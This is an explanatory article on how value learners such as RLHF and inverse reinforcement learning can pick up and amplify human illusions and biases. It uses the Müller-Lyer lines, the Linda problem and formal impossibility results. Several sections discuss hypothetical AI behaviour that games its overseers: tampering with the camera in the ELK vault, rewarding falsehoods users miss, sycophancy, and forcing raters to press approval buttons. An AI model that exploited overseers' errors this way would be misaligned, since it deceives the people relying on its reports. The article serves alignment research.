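# Value learners that amplify human perceptual and cognitive illusions

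## How machines learn what people want, and what an illusion is

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their behavior, ratings or reports, and then acts on that inference. Engineers build such systems because most human goals are hard to write as a formula. Chess is an exception, since its goal can be written as a score of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has such a formula for scrambling an egg or giving helpful medical advice, so the system learns the goal from people.

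Some human mistakes are regular enough for a machine to learn. Someone who looks at a certain pair of equal lines will repeatedly report that one is longer. A system that predicts such reports well will predict the mistake too. If the system also produces whatever it predicts people will rate highly, it may produce things that cause the mistake.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

The older of the two main ways of learning values is inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation, and trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The inverse method starts from behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*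 (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists arrived at much the same idea independently. They use it to ask, for instance, how Danes would fare if their government cut its very high tax on new cars.

Steinhardt and Evans, two AI researchers writing for the AI Alignment Forum, describe the procedure. A researcher first specifies the possible situations, the possible actions, and how each action changes the situation. For driving, these are the car's positions, the movements of the controls, and the physics that connects them. The researcher then records what an expert driver does. For each candidate reward function, a program works out how someone with that reward function would drive and how probable the recorded actions would be for that driver. Candidates that make the recorded actions probable gain support.

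The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its engineers used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million adjustable numbers, which captures how travelers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Routes recommended using this function were 16 to 24% better on the engineers' measure of route quality. Some methods, such as apprenticeship learning, have a less ambitious goal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes apprenticeship learning as requiring only that the inferred reward function produce behavior that matches a human's.

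### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, collects judgments where the older method collects actions. Developers use it widely to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It has three steps:

1. People called annotators read two outputs for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons. It gives each output a single score, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the annotators' choices as well as possible.
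3. The language model generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model toward outputs that score highly.

Annotators take part only in the first step. The third step optimizes the language model against a prediction of what annotators would have preferred, often on outputs that no annotator has read.

Some developers doubt that human judges can supervise AI systems unaided indefinitely. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans. They expect supervision to get harder as a system's abilities outgrow its overseer's, and they intend to use AI to help people oversee sufficiently powerful systems. Plain RLHF gives annotators no AI help, and their mistakes go into the reward model.

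### The standard model of choice

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is this:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here the rewards r(A) and r(B) are how much the person values each option. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the option they value more.

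Suppose answer A is worth 3 points to someone and answer B is worth 1. With β = 1, the formula gives logistic(2), or about 0.88, so this person picks A about 88 times in 100. With β = 0.25, that drops to about 62. At β = 0 the person picks each answer half the time, and at very high β they almost never pick B.

As long as β is above zero, a judge picks the better option more often than not. The errors are noise, meaning that they vary at random and average out over enough judgments. A single judge with β = 0.25 is unreliable, but the majority of 101 such judges, choosing independently, would pick A about 99 times in 100.

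The randomness need not be a mistake. Rawat and Rust note that economists who use the same formula usually attribute the randomness to the observer's seeing only part of what the person choosing can see. A driver who turns off the fast road may have noticed something missing from the data.

Systematic error pushes judgments in the same direction whenever the same conditions hold, so collecting more judgments doesn't remove it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a model with a fixed β can't account for this error, because it treats every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform random noise. Researchers have tried building particular human errors into models of choice, but *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) objects that real people show all of those errors at once, along with many that nobody has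 modeled yet.

### Two lines and a bank teller

Illusions are good examples of systematic error because one can often show that the judgment is wrong. Philosophers commonly define an illusion as an experience in which someone perceives a real object that appears other than it is. *The Problem of Perception* (2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a white wall that looks yellow in peculiar lighting. In a hallucination, there is no object to perceive. The illusions that matter for value learning are those in which the difference between how something seems and how it is can be predicted. These can be errors of perception or of judgment.

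The German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described the best-known perceptual illusion in 1889. It uses two horizontal lines of equal length. The first has two short fins at each end that fold back over the line, like a double-headed arrow. The second looks longer because its fins open outward, away from the line.

*Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes an early measurement of the Müller-Lyer illusion, made by the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers in the Torres Strait around 1900. Rivers drew the figure on a sliding box and had each person make ten settings, moving the slide until the two lines seemed equal. All of the Murray Islanders showed the illusion, though less strongly than English adults. If the errors had been random, some settings would have been too long and others too short, and their average would have been about right. Psychologists still disagree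 about what causes the illusion.

Knowing about the illusion doesn't make it go away. The philosopher Jerry Fodor observed that a person who has watched someone measure the lines "still finds one looking longer than the other."

The cognitive case is the Linda problem, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared a great deal about discrimination and marched against nuclear power. When 142 undergraduates were asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% picked the second. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Nobody needs to know the real odds about Linda to see that the answer is wrong. This is useful because probabilities, unlike the lengths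 of lines, can seldom be measured.

An obvious worry is that the students misread the question, taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways around this:

- When 119 new students rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes little sense, 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as likelier.
- When the plain option became a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement," the error rate fell to 57%.
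- When students chose which statement to bet on for $10, it was 56%.

So wording probably accounts for some of the effect, but most people got even the clearest versions wrong. Expertise in the subject didn't prevent the error either. When practicing internists ranked the symptoms a patient was likely to have, violations averaged 91%.

The error also depends on the conditions, as a systematic error must by definition. In a different problem, about men in British Columbia, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked for the number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, the share of students making this error fell to 25%.

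Suppose a developer used the 142 answers about Linda as training comparisons, with β = 1. To reproduce an 85% majority, the reward model has to score the feminist bank teller about 1.73 points above the bank teller. Another thousand students answering in the same proportions would only make that estimate more precise. Lowering β to allow for less reliable judges widens the gap, to 3.47 points at β = 0.5, and no positive value of β puts the two statements in the right order.

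Noise in people's thinking may produce systematic errors in their answers. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, call the Linda error one of the most extensively replicated violations of probability theory, but they also describe accounts that trace it to noise. In one of these, people estimate a probability from a few cases that come to mind, and rely more on a middling default when they recall fewer cases. Combinations of events bring fewer cases to mind, so the estimate for an unlikely combination is pulled up toward the middle more than the estimates for its parts. If this account is right, a value learner picks up a systematic bias that a random process produced.

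Tversky and Kahneman doubted that people have sound beliefs underneath their errors. They quoted the statistician Dennis Lindley's hope that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out," and said they didn't share it. In their view, the same mental processes produce both good and bad judgments. If they are right, it would be harder to remove the errors from human feedback and keep the sound judgments.

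### Appearance, belief and want

A report can express at least three things: how something appears to a person, what the person believes about it, and what the person wants. The first two can differ, as the Müller-Lyer figure shows. Before measuring the lines, a viewer sees one as longer and believes that it is longer. After measuring, the viewer no longer believes this, but the line still looks longer. The viewer would then honestly give different answers when asked which line looks longer and which line is longer.

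Something similar happens with Linda. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error much less often, 36% of the time, when they saw the two statements side by side. But when the question didn't prompt them to compare the statements, doctoral students with advanced training in statistics and decision theory ranked them much as beginners did. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that training hadn't changed the intuition but had taught people when to overrule it. Some untrained students may never have meant to state a considered belief. One of them, after accepting that the rule was valid, said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

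What people want is separate from what they believe, and a system that mistakes a belief for a want will serve them badly. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A program built to assume that the person knew the closing time will infer that they wanted a walk, when they wanted a drink. Similarly, someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. Each explanation of the same action implies something different about what the person wants.

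An annotator's choice between two outputs is just as ambiguous. Two people might each compare photographs of wooden rails and pick the pair that looks equal in length. One is hanging the rails as decoration and cares only about how they look, whatever their measured lengths. The other is building a bed frame and needs the rails to be the same length. The comparison data will contain the same choice from both.

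## The argument that better prediction of human judgments can make outcomes worse

A system trained on the choices of both rail buyers would learn to find rails that look equal in length, and it would get better at this as its predictions of their choices improved. That suits the decorator, but the other buyer may end up with a crooked bed.

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues in item 20 that people who rate AI outputs make errors that are "regular, compactly describable, predictable," so the best explanation of their ratings also predicts the errors. That explanation correctly predicts that raters will give higher scores to the cases that cause these errors. He adds that a system that perfectly learned and maximized the raters' rewards would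 kill them.

There is a modest claim here, that better prediction can make outcomes worse, and a drastic one, that the outcome is death. The modest claim needs only four premises:

1. People's judgments of outcomes contain systematic errors.
2. A model that predicts the judgments accurately enough will predict those errors.
3. The system brings about whichever outcome has the highest predicted judgment.
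4. Some outcome within the system's reach triggers an error strongly enough to get a higher judgment than the outcome that is actually best.

If all four hold, improving the model can make the system's output worse by the standard the judges intended to apply. But better prediction also removes many of the model's own mistakes, and it helps when no outcome the system can reach exploits a human error.

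### A line as long as possible

Suppose a system has 100 units to spend on making a line as long as possible. Each centimeter costs 1 unit. For 10 units the system can add full Müller-Lyer fins that open outward, and these make people judge the line to be 20% longer than it is. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Spent on length | Spent on fins | Actual length | Judged length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
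| Plain line | 100 | 0 | 100 cm | 100 cm |
| Line with fins | 90 | 10 | 90 cm | 108 cm |

Two learners train on people's estimates of many such lines. One can't represent fins, so it learns only that longer lines get higher estimates. It puts everything into length and makes a line of 100 cm. The other predicts the estimates perfectly. It adds fins and makes a line of 90 cm, because people would judge that line to be 108 cm long and the plain one to be 100 cm. It wouldn't choose smaller fins. If half-size fins shortened the line by half as much and had half the effect, the judged length would be 95 × 1.1, or 104.5 cm.

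So the learner that predicts human judgments better makes the shorter line. But if the customer is a sign painter who wants the line to look long, the learner that bought the fins made the right choice, and the other gave up 8 cm of apparent length. As with the rails, we can't tell from the training data which customer the system is working for.

### Accuracy leads to imitation

The AI researcher Paul Christiano found a similar difficulty in an idealized case he calls the easy goal inference problem. A machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, so it has nothing left to predict. It only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

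A perfectly accurate model of someone's behavior lets a machine do exactly what that person would do, mistakes included. To do better, the machine needs a model of the person's mistakes to determine which parts of the behavior to discard. Christiano writes that this model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Ordinary training doesn't supply it, because training selects for accuracy, and accuracy doesn't show which parts of a decision are good and which are bad. Theorists have since proved limits on what behavior alone can reveal.

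In the line example, a model of mistakes would include that fins inflate estimates by 20%. The learner could divide 108 by 1.2, get 90, and leave the fins out. If it made the same correction for the sign painter, it would produce the wrong line, so the model also has to include what counts as a mistake for this customer.

Christiano accepts that simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally with some noise. He doubts that the approach can work for designing a city or running a company.

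A system that maximizes predicted human judgments can do worse than one that imitates human behavior. A machine that copied a human draftsman would draw few lines with fins. A learner that perfectly predicts human estimates of length searches as many lines as it can, including ones no draftsman would think of, for the one with the highest estimate. The error in those estimates, which hardly affected the draftsman's work, then determines which line the learner chooses.

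### The fact, or what someone would say about it

A model can predict people's answers to a question by representing the fact in question, or by representing what people would say about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difference with an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond, and the owners watch through a camera. Many of the system's plans are too complicated for the owners to follow. So the system predicts what the camera would show after each plan, and another model predicts how people would evaluate that footage. The system then carries out the plan with the best predicted evaluation. That plan might be to swap the diamond for a fake or to tamper with the camera.

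To predict the footage correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering. Developers might therefore train an extra component, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases where people are confident of the answer and hope that its answers stay truthful in harder cases.

This training could produce two different reporters. A "direct translator" puts what the system represents about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage. If asked the length of the line with fins, the direct translator would answer 90 cm and the human simulator would answer 108 cm.

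If the people answering the training questions never make mistakes, both reporters fit the data equally well, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find. If the answers contain mistakes, training favors the human simulator because it reproduces them.

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an earlier article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives a reason to expect this preference. In its example, one person puts objects on a pedestal, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. The press is the last step in a chain of events: a strawberry sits on the pedestal, and the observer sees it, thinks it is a strawberry, and presses the button. A model of strawberries predicts most of the presses, but a model of what makes the observer think of strawberries also predicts the presses for convincing plastic ones. If the observer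 slips on a banana peel and presses the button while looking at a scarf, a model has to include the banana peel to explain the press. Concepts closer to the button predict better because the effects of everything earlier in the chain pass through them.

The system also can't find out what people meant by experimenting. If it makes a plastic strawberry to test whether plastic ones count, the observer is fooled and presses the button, and the system records that plastic ones count. According to Arbital, the problem may stay hidden until a system is intelligent enough to model the observer. Before then, strawberries are the best explanation of the button presses that it can represent, just as length was for the learner that couldn't represent fins.

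*What Values May an AI Learn?* (Skade, 2026) applies the argument to honesty. It considers a simplified chatbot in which one part predicts how the user will respond and another, the critic, learns to predict the user's rating from the first part's internal state. The critic could learn to favor either text that matches what the system represents as true or text that matches what the user believes. Skade judges the two rules about equally simple, but the rule based on the user's beliefs predicts ratings better. It correctly predicts high ratings for falsehoods that the user doesn't catch and low ratings for truths that the user wrongly rejects. The critic would therefore learn that rule, even though the developers were trying to reward honesty.

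Skade doesn't claim that this describes today's chatbots. Large language models have no separate critic of this kind, and they start out by learning from human text, which Skade thinks probably has a lot to do with why they are mostly nice. Skade also leaves open how much harm the problem would do in a more capable system, which could range from some lost value to a catastrophe, depending on the details.

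### How a small error could do great harm

All this supports the modest claim, but losing 10 cm of line is far from lethal. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), a written dialogue, discusses the gap between small losses and catastrophe. Tyre accepts that a reward model will be wrong in some places and that people will lose something there, but doesn't see why a model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic.

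John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replies that a slightly inaccurate measure of quality wouldn't be a problem if its errors were small everywhere. Suppose that judged quality differs from actual quality by at most e for every available option. The best option is then judged at most e below its actual quality. The system chooses an option that is judged at least as good, and whose actual quality is at most e below its judged quality. The chosen option is therefore at most 2e worse than the best one. The line example has a similar limit. If fins never inflate an estimate by more than 20%, any line judged longer than the plain 100 cm line must measure at least 100/1.2, or about 83.3 cm.

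Suppose a doctored ruler that makes any line measure 1,000 cm is also on sale, for 99 units. The purchase with the highest judged length is then the ruler and a 1 cm line. The system searches for the highest score, so one huge error within its reach is enough to cause a bad choice, even if people judge ordinary lines correctly and lines with fins nearly so. Wentworth similarly argues that Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes for it, is about whether the measure generalizes, and that a rough approximation is harmless as long as it is roughly right everywhere.

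Tyre wasn't sure about that. At 20, Tyre had tried to maximize pages read per day and drifted toward light, quick books, even though the situation wasn't strange or new. Like the fins, this looks like a moderate error with a moderate loss. But Tyre came to agree that the dangerous case is a model that is very wrong where it has little data.

Wentworth thinks human ratings are far off in many situations, including everyday ones. Someone might spend 95% of a day at a theme park waiting in line, but the lines might make up only 30% of what they remember. A park that optimized for ratings given afterward would have little reason to shorten the lines. Wentworth doesn't expect errors like these to kill anyone by themselves, but they make ratings differ from happiness during training, so a system gets more reward by pursuing ratings than by pursuing happiness.

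The drastic claim is that such a system, once powerful, might lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the approval button, or fill the ratings database with approvals. Tyre objected that training would punish anything of the sort. Wentworth answered that a system that understood its training would behave well toward simulated people, because the real raters watching from outside would disapprove if it didn't. If it put the real raters in the suits, however, their ratings would be excellent. The system would only have to model the rating process correctly, without deceiving anyone or planning beyond the current task.

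Tyre still suspected that simple lessons the system learned before it could model its raters, such as not hurting people, might survive. Wentworth thought an AI would probably rely less than humans do on such instincts. By the end, Tyre thought the argument was a good guess about superintelligence but expected things to turn out strangely in ways nobody had predicted. This seems a fair conclusion, since the dialogue doesn't test either view. The suits and the database work like the doctored ruler, but on a larger scale. A system would need to have such options available and be able to predict their effects, perhaps without having seen anything like them in training.

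Even unlimited optimization doesn't always turn an error into a loss. A commenter on the dialogue and Drake Thomas had proved theorems about scores that are the sum of actual quality and an error. If the two are independent and extreme quality is more common than extreme error, selecting harder for a high score keeps raising actual quality. Another commenter replied that quality and error often aren't independent. They aren't in the line example, because money spent on fins can't be spent on length.

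### Having a concept and aiming at it

Learning the right concept before anyone rates its work may not stop a system from pursuing high ratings. Tyre imagined giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations, from picnics to working hard on a project, and asked whether it would learn a good enough concept of happiness. Wentworth expected that it would, and thought that even unlabeled data would be enough. But a system can use a concept to understand the world without choosing its actions to satisfy it, just as a good con artist can understand what a victim wants without trying to provide it. When making people happy and earning high ratings require different actions in training, the ratings determine the reward, so Wentworth expected training to produce a system that aims at ratings.

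Wentworth (2020) took the objection seriously in *Alignment By Default*, putting the chance that systems trained to predict the world end up with a simple internal representation of human values at about 70%. Later training on human feedback might then lead a system to use that representation, because it already exists and fits the feedback well.

The feedback has to be good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal the process that produced it. In the line example, suppose people's estimates are so scattered that the noise hides the effect of the fins. A learner that already has the concept of length would use it and make a 100 cm line. More estimates from the same judges would average out the noise and reveal the effect of the fins. The learner would then switch to 90 cm, so the extra data would make the outcome worse. Wentworth warned in 2020 that the right range of data quality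 may not exist, and guessed that the whole route to a safe system had about a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

The model might never have learned the right concept. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* argues that training on internet text rewards a model for learning how people decide whether something is a tree, because this helps predict what they write, but does not similarly reward it for learning what is actually a tree. Feedback training would then lead the model to use a concept that already included human error. This worry is weaker for systems that also have to predict cameras and instruments, as the one in the vault does.

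### Which steps depend on evidence

By definition, the best possible predictor of human judgments predicts the systematic errors in them, if it has the information on which those errors depend. Whether a real neural network does so is an empirical question. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) review evidence that neural networks learn simpler patterns first. If the standard people intended is simple for the model and their errors add complexity, the model may learn the standard without the errors. Harris, Corra and colleagues cite experiments by Burns and colleagues in which strong models, trained on answers from weaker ones, corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes.

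Some errors remained, and Harris and colleagues expect systematic errors to be the hardest to correct. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse the user's view even when that view is wrong. If raters reward agreement, the simple rule of agreeing with the user explains many ratings. By the same reasoning, a network should learn a simple, frequent illusion sooner than a rare, complicated one, though only experiments can show how much training enlarges a particular bias.

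The premise that a system chooses by predicted judgment also needs checking. The line example assumes it. RLHF comes close, but the finished language model can answer without using the reward model's scores. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system trained with reward does not necessarily learn to pursue reward. The argument applies to common training methods that adjust behavior directly, without building a model of the world to plan with.

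The objection weakens the drastic claim more than the modest one. Suppose a system sometimes draws fins by chance during training, and those drawings score 108. Training will make fins more common whether or not the system represents reward. If the system never draws fins, training can't reinforce them. Wentworth reads Yudkowsky's item 20 as a claim about what happens if a system does optimize hard for human ratings, which leaves open whether training on ratings produces such a system.

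Finally, overseers can limit which of their errors a system is able to exploit. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects anonymous comments by eight team members on Yudkowsky's list. One mostly agreed with item 20 but called it misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit the remaining systematic errors. Another agreed with the statement but was unsure whether developers could build enough self-correction into the parts of human feedback that matter most. In the line example, a judge with a tape measure would no longer be fooled by the fins, and a learner that predicted the judge perfectly would make the line the full 100 cm.

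## What behavior alone cannot reveal

The judge with the tape measure helps only because someone has already decided that length matters. A value learner can't discover this from behavior alone, however much data it has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this limit holds even for a learner that can already predict everything a person would do, like the machine in Christiano's easy goal inference problem.

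### One choice, five explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1. The planner p, which includes the person's biases, turns R into behavior. The behavior is a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π.

Every possible reward function fits some planner. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces π.

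Suppose a customer chooses the 90 cm line with fins over the plain 100 cm line. Each row below gives a possible explanation for that choice.

| Planner | Reward for fins | Reward for plain line | Better line for this customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the fins whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Takes the line with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Fins |
| Takes the line with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Plain |
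| Overrates fins by 20%, then takes the higher | 0.9 | 1 | Plain |
| Reverses all signs, overrates fins by 20%, then takes the higher | −0.9 | −1 | Fins |

The top three rows are examples of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which do little more than restate the behavior. In general form they are:

- (p_π, 0), where the planner always produces π and the person wants nothing.
- (p_g, R_π), where R_π gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This person never makes a mistake.
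- (−p_g, −R_π), where the person always does what they least want to do.

The fourth row, (p, R), is the explanation most people would give, that the customer wants length and fell for an illusion. The last row, (−p, −R), reverses both the planner and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that reverses the signs of the rewards and then does what p does. The two reversals cancel, so (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behavior as (p, R).

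Watching the customer make other choices doesn't help distinguish the fourth explanation from the fifth, because both predict every choice equally well. For example, a customer offered plain lines of 80 and 100 cm takes the longer one. They got what they wanted according to the fourth explanation, but according to the fifth they wanted a short line and chose badly.

This ambiguity can change what is best, and it remains even after the learner has seen the person act in many different environments. It therefore differs from two better-known kinds of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. In the first, rewards differ only by an added constant or a positive multiplier, which doesn't change what is best. The second goes away once the learner has seen the person act in enough different environments.

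The possible harm is large. Regret is the value that a machine loses by acting badly: the most it could have achieved by the person's real reward function, minus what it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for a related problem. For any policy π that the machine follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever policy the machine chooses, some reward function that it can't rule out gives that policy at least half the largest loss any policy could have. With the two lines, the largest possible loss is 2, the distance from −1 to 1. A machine that always supplies fins loses 2 if fins are really worth −1 and the plain line 1. Tossing a coin limits the worst expected loss to 1, and no other policy has a lower limit.

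### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring simple ones. To make this precise, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits the person yields π through one short step, applying p to R. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself.
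2. A few more lines of code turn π into any of the degenerate pairs.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

Suppose the shortest program for π takes 1,000,000 bits, and each of these conversions takes at most 100. Every fitting pair then takes at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,100. The mirror-image pair is about as complex as the original, since its program only adds two minus signs.

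A sensible explanation probably needs more bits, because it has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, both across and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

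This last step is a conjecture, but the tie between R and −R doesn't depend on it. The tie also remains if we count a program's running time as well as its length. It does depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single symbol, but they would have to know the right answer first.

People nevertheless often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are premises about what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these premises, a limit they compare to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. A learner needs such assumptions too, and choosing them is partly an ethical question.

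Examining a person's internal reasoning might help show what they want. In one example, Alice is playing poker with a full house, and she calls when Bob bets confidently. She may want money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging his hand by his confidence. These two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, a reader could check whether it estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his behavior. But this check relies on the program's labels meaning what they seem to mean, and on having labels at all, which a brain does not.

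The same ambiguity can give a system a reason to change people. Imagine a reader who already gets as much as possible out of life by their own standards, worth 0.50 on some scale. A system could make this reader crave badges in a game, which are easy to supply. The reader would then score 1 by the new craving and 0.49 by the old standards. If the system gives a 5% probability to the theory that the craving is what the reader really wants in that situation, changing the reader has an expected value of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.49, or about 0.516. That beats 0.50. (The numbers are invented, but the calculation is Armstrong and Mindermann's.)

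### The smoker and the procrastinator

Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, who has smoked for years and would go on smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. He may enjoy smoking and value it, or he may be addicted and in denial about his health, or he may expect to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior accurately across a wide range of hypothetical situations, so even unlimited data of this kind wouldn't lead a standard algorithm to reject it.

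How a system should help Bob depends on which of the two theories is true. A system that thought Bob valued smoking might offer him cigarettes at odd moments. Steinhardt and Evans don't think not offering them would be paternalistic, because the system wouldn't be imposing anyone else's values on him. People use their knowledge of addiction to choose between the theories, but that knowledge is hard to write down as a formal assumption.

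A learner can also go wrong by misjudging what people know or can do. Someone who keeps forgetting their password and resetting it may appear to enjoy resetting passwords. If a learner wrongly assumes that a person could have taken some action, it may infer that they were determined not to take it.

Long-term plans make values hard to infer from behavior for a different reason. Suppose someone does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that this person likes boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. The true theory, that the person wants the goal, could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would bring it below 99%. Training that selects for accuracy would then favor the wrong theory, and a system that relied on that theory would expect the person to ignore a shortcut to the goal.

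Closer observation might show whether someone is studying for an exam or for fun, since people study differently in each case. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable, but warn that models of an underlying mechanism sometimes predict worse than cruder ones. They cite programs using short runs of words, which had predicted text better than programs built on grammar. This example is weaker evidence now that large neural networks predict text far better than either.

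Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. Doing the task loses her 1 point. One version of the learner treated her as rational apart from random noise. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less than 1 point to her. When she finished after all, it could account for the delay only as noise, and its estimate went back to roughly where it had started. A second version never assigned a high probability to her not caring, but the researchers had to build in the possibility that Alice discounts the future the way procrastinators do.

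### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Engineers avoid the problem of unlimited explanations by assuming a particular planner, usually the standard model of choice with its rationality parameter β. No such model describes people exactly, so engineers need to know how inaccurate it can be and still be safe to use.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyzes learners that have unlimited data but may have the wrong model of how a person's behavior depends on their reward function. Such a learner finds a reward function that would produce the observed behavior if its model were true. The paper determines when this reward function has the same best policies as the person's real one and, more strictly, when it ranks all policies in the same order.

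The standard model correctly identifies the best policies as long as people take every action at least occasionally and take the best action most often. To get the whole ranking right, it must be right about everything except β. Suppose someone values three answers at 3, 2 and 1 points, and picks them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. The learner correctly ranks the 3-point answer first, but it ranks the 1-point answer above the 2-point one. If the 3-point answer becomes unavailable, the learner will choose the worse of the remaining two.

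A learner that assumes people always act optimally can't tolerate any error in that assumption. Another common model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people give up some reward to keep their behavior random. A learner using this model gets the whole ranking right only if it is wrong about nothing except how much weight people put on randomness.

These results help with noisy judges, but not with strong illusions. When 85% of students pick the feminist bank teller, the correct answer is no longer the most common one, and the standard model is not robust to errors this common.

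None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount rate (how much less a reward counts for each step of delay) or a wrong account of how actions change the world. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct result, but left the question for later work. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that it need not. The paper measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for functions that rank policies identically, to 1. However close a wrong discount rate is to the real one, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, a distance they consider very large.

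Suppose a learner assumes that a reward one step away counts for 0.90 of an immediate one. A reward function might give 900 points for entering a room and subtract 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The delayed penalty is then worth 900 points on entry, so the two cancel and have no effect on the person's behavior. If a delayed reward actually counts for 0.91, the penalty is worth 910, and every visit loses 10 points. That loss could outweigh everything else the person cares about. The learner cannot infer from behavior whether the reward function contains such a hidden pair of rewards, and published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely.

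Small errors in the observed behavior can be just as serious by this measure. If someone chooses A over B 50.1% of the time, a tiny error reverses the inferred preference. That person would lose little, since they hardly cared which they got, but the distance measure does not account for how strong a preference is.

These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that learners usually fail. A learner might never consider anything as odd as the 900-point payment. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions could remove some of the bad cases, but the person's real reward function has to be among those that remain.

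### When better models of people do help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they too began with a bad case. For any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any dataset, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the maximum possible, even though the recorded actions are the ones this person was most likely to take.

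In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. This person prefers low numbers but greatly overrates a very narrow range of numbers around 1. If the only recorded choice is 1, the learner infers a strong preference for high numbers. This can happen even when the learner's assumed model of the person is almost perfect outside that range.

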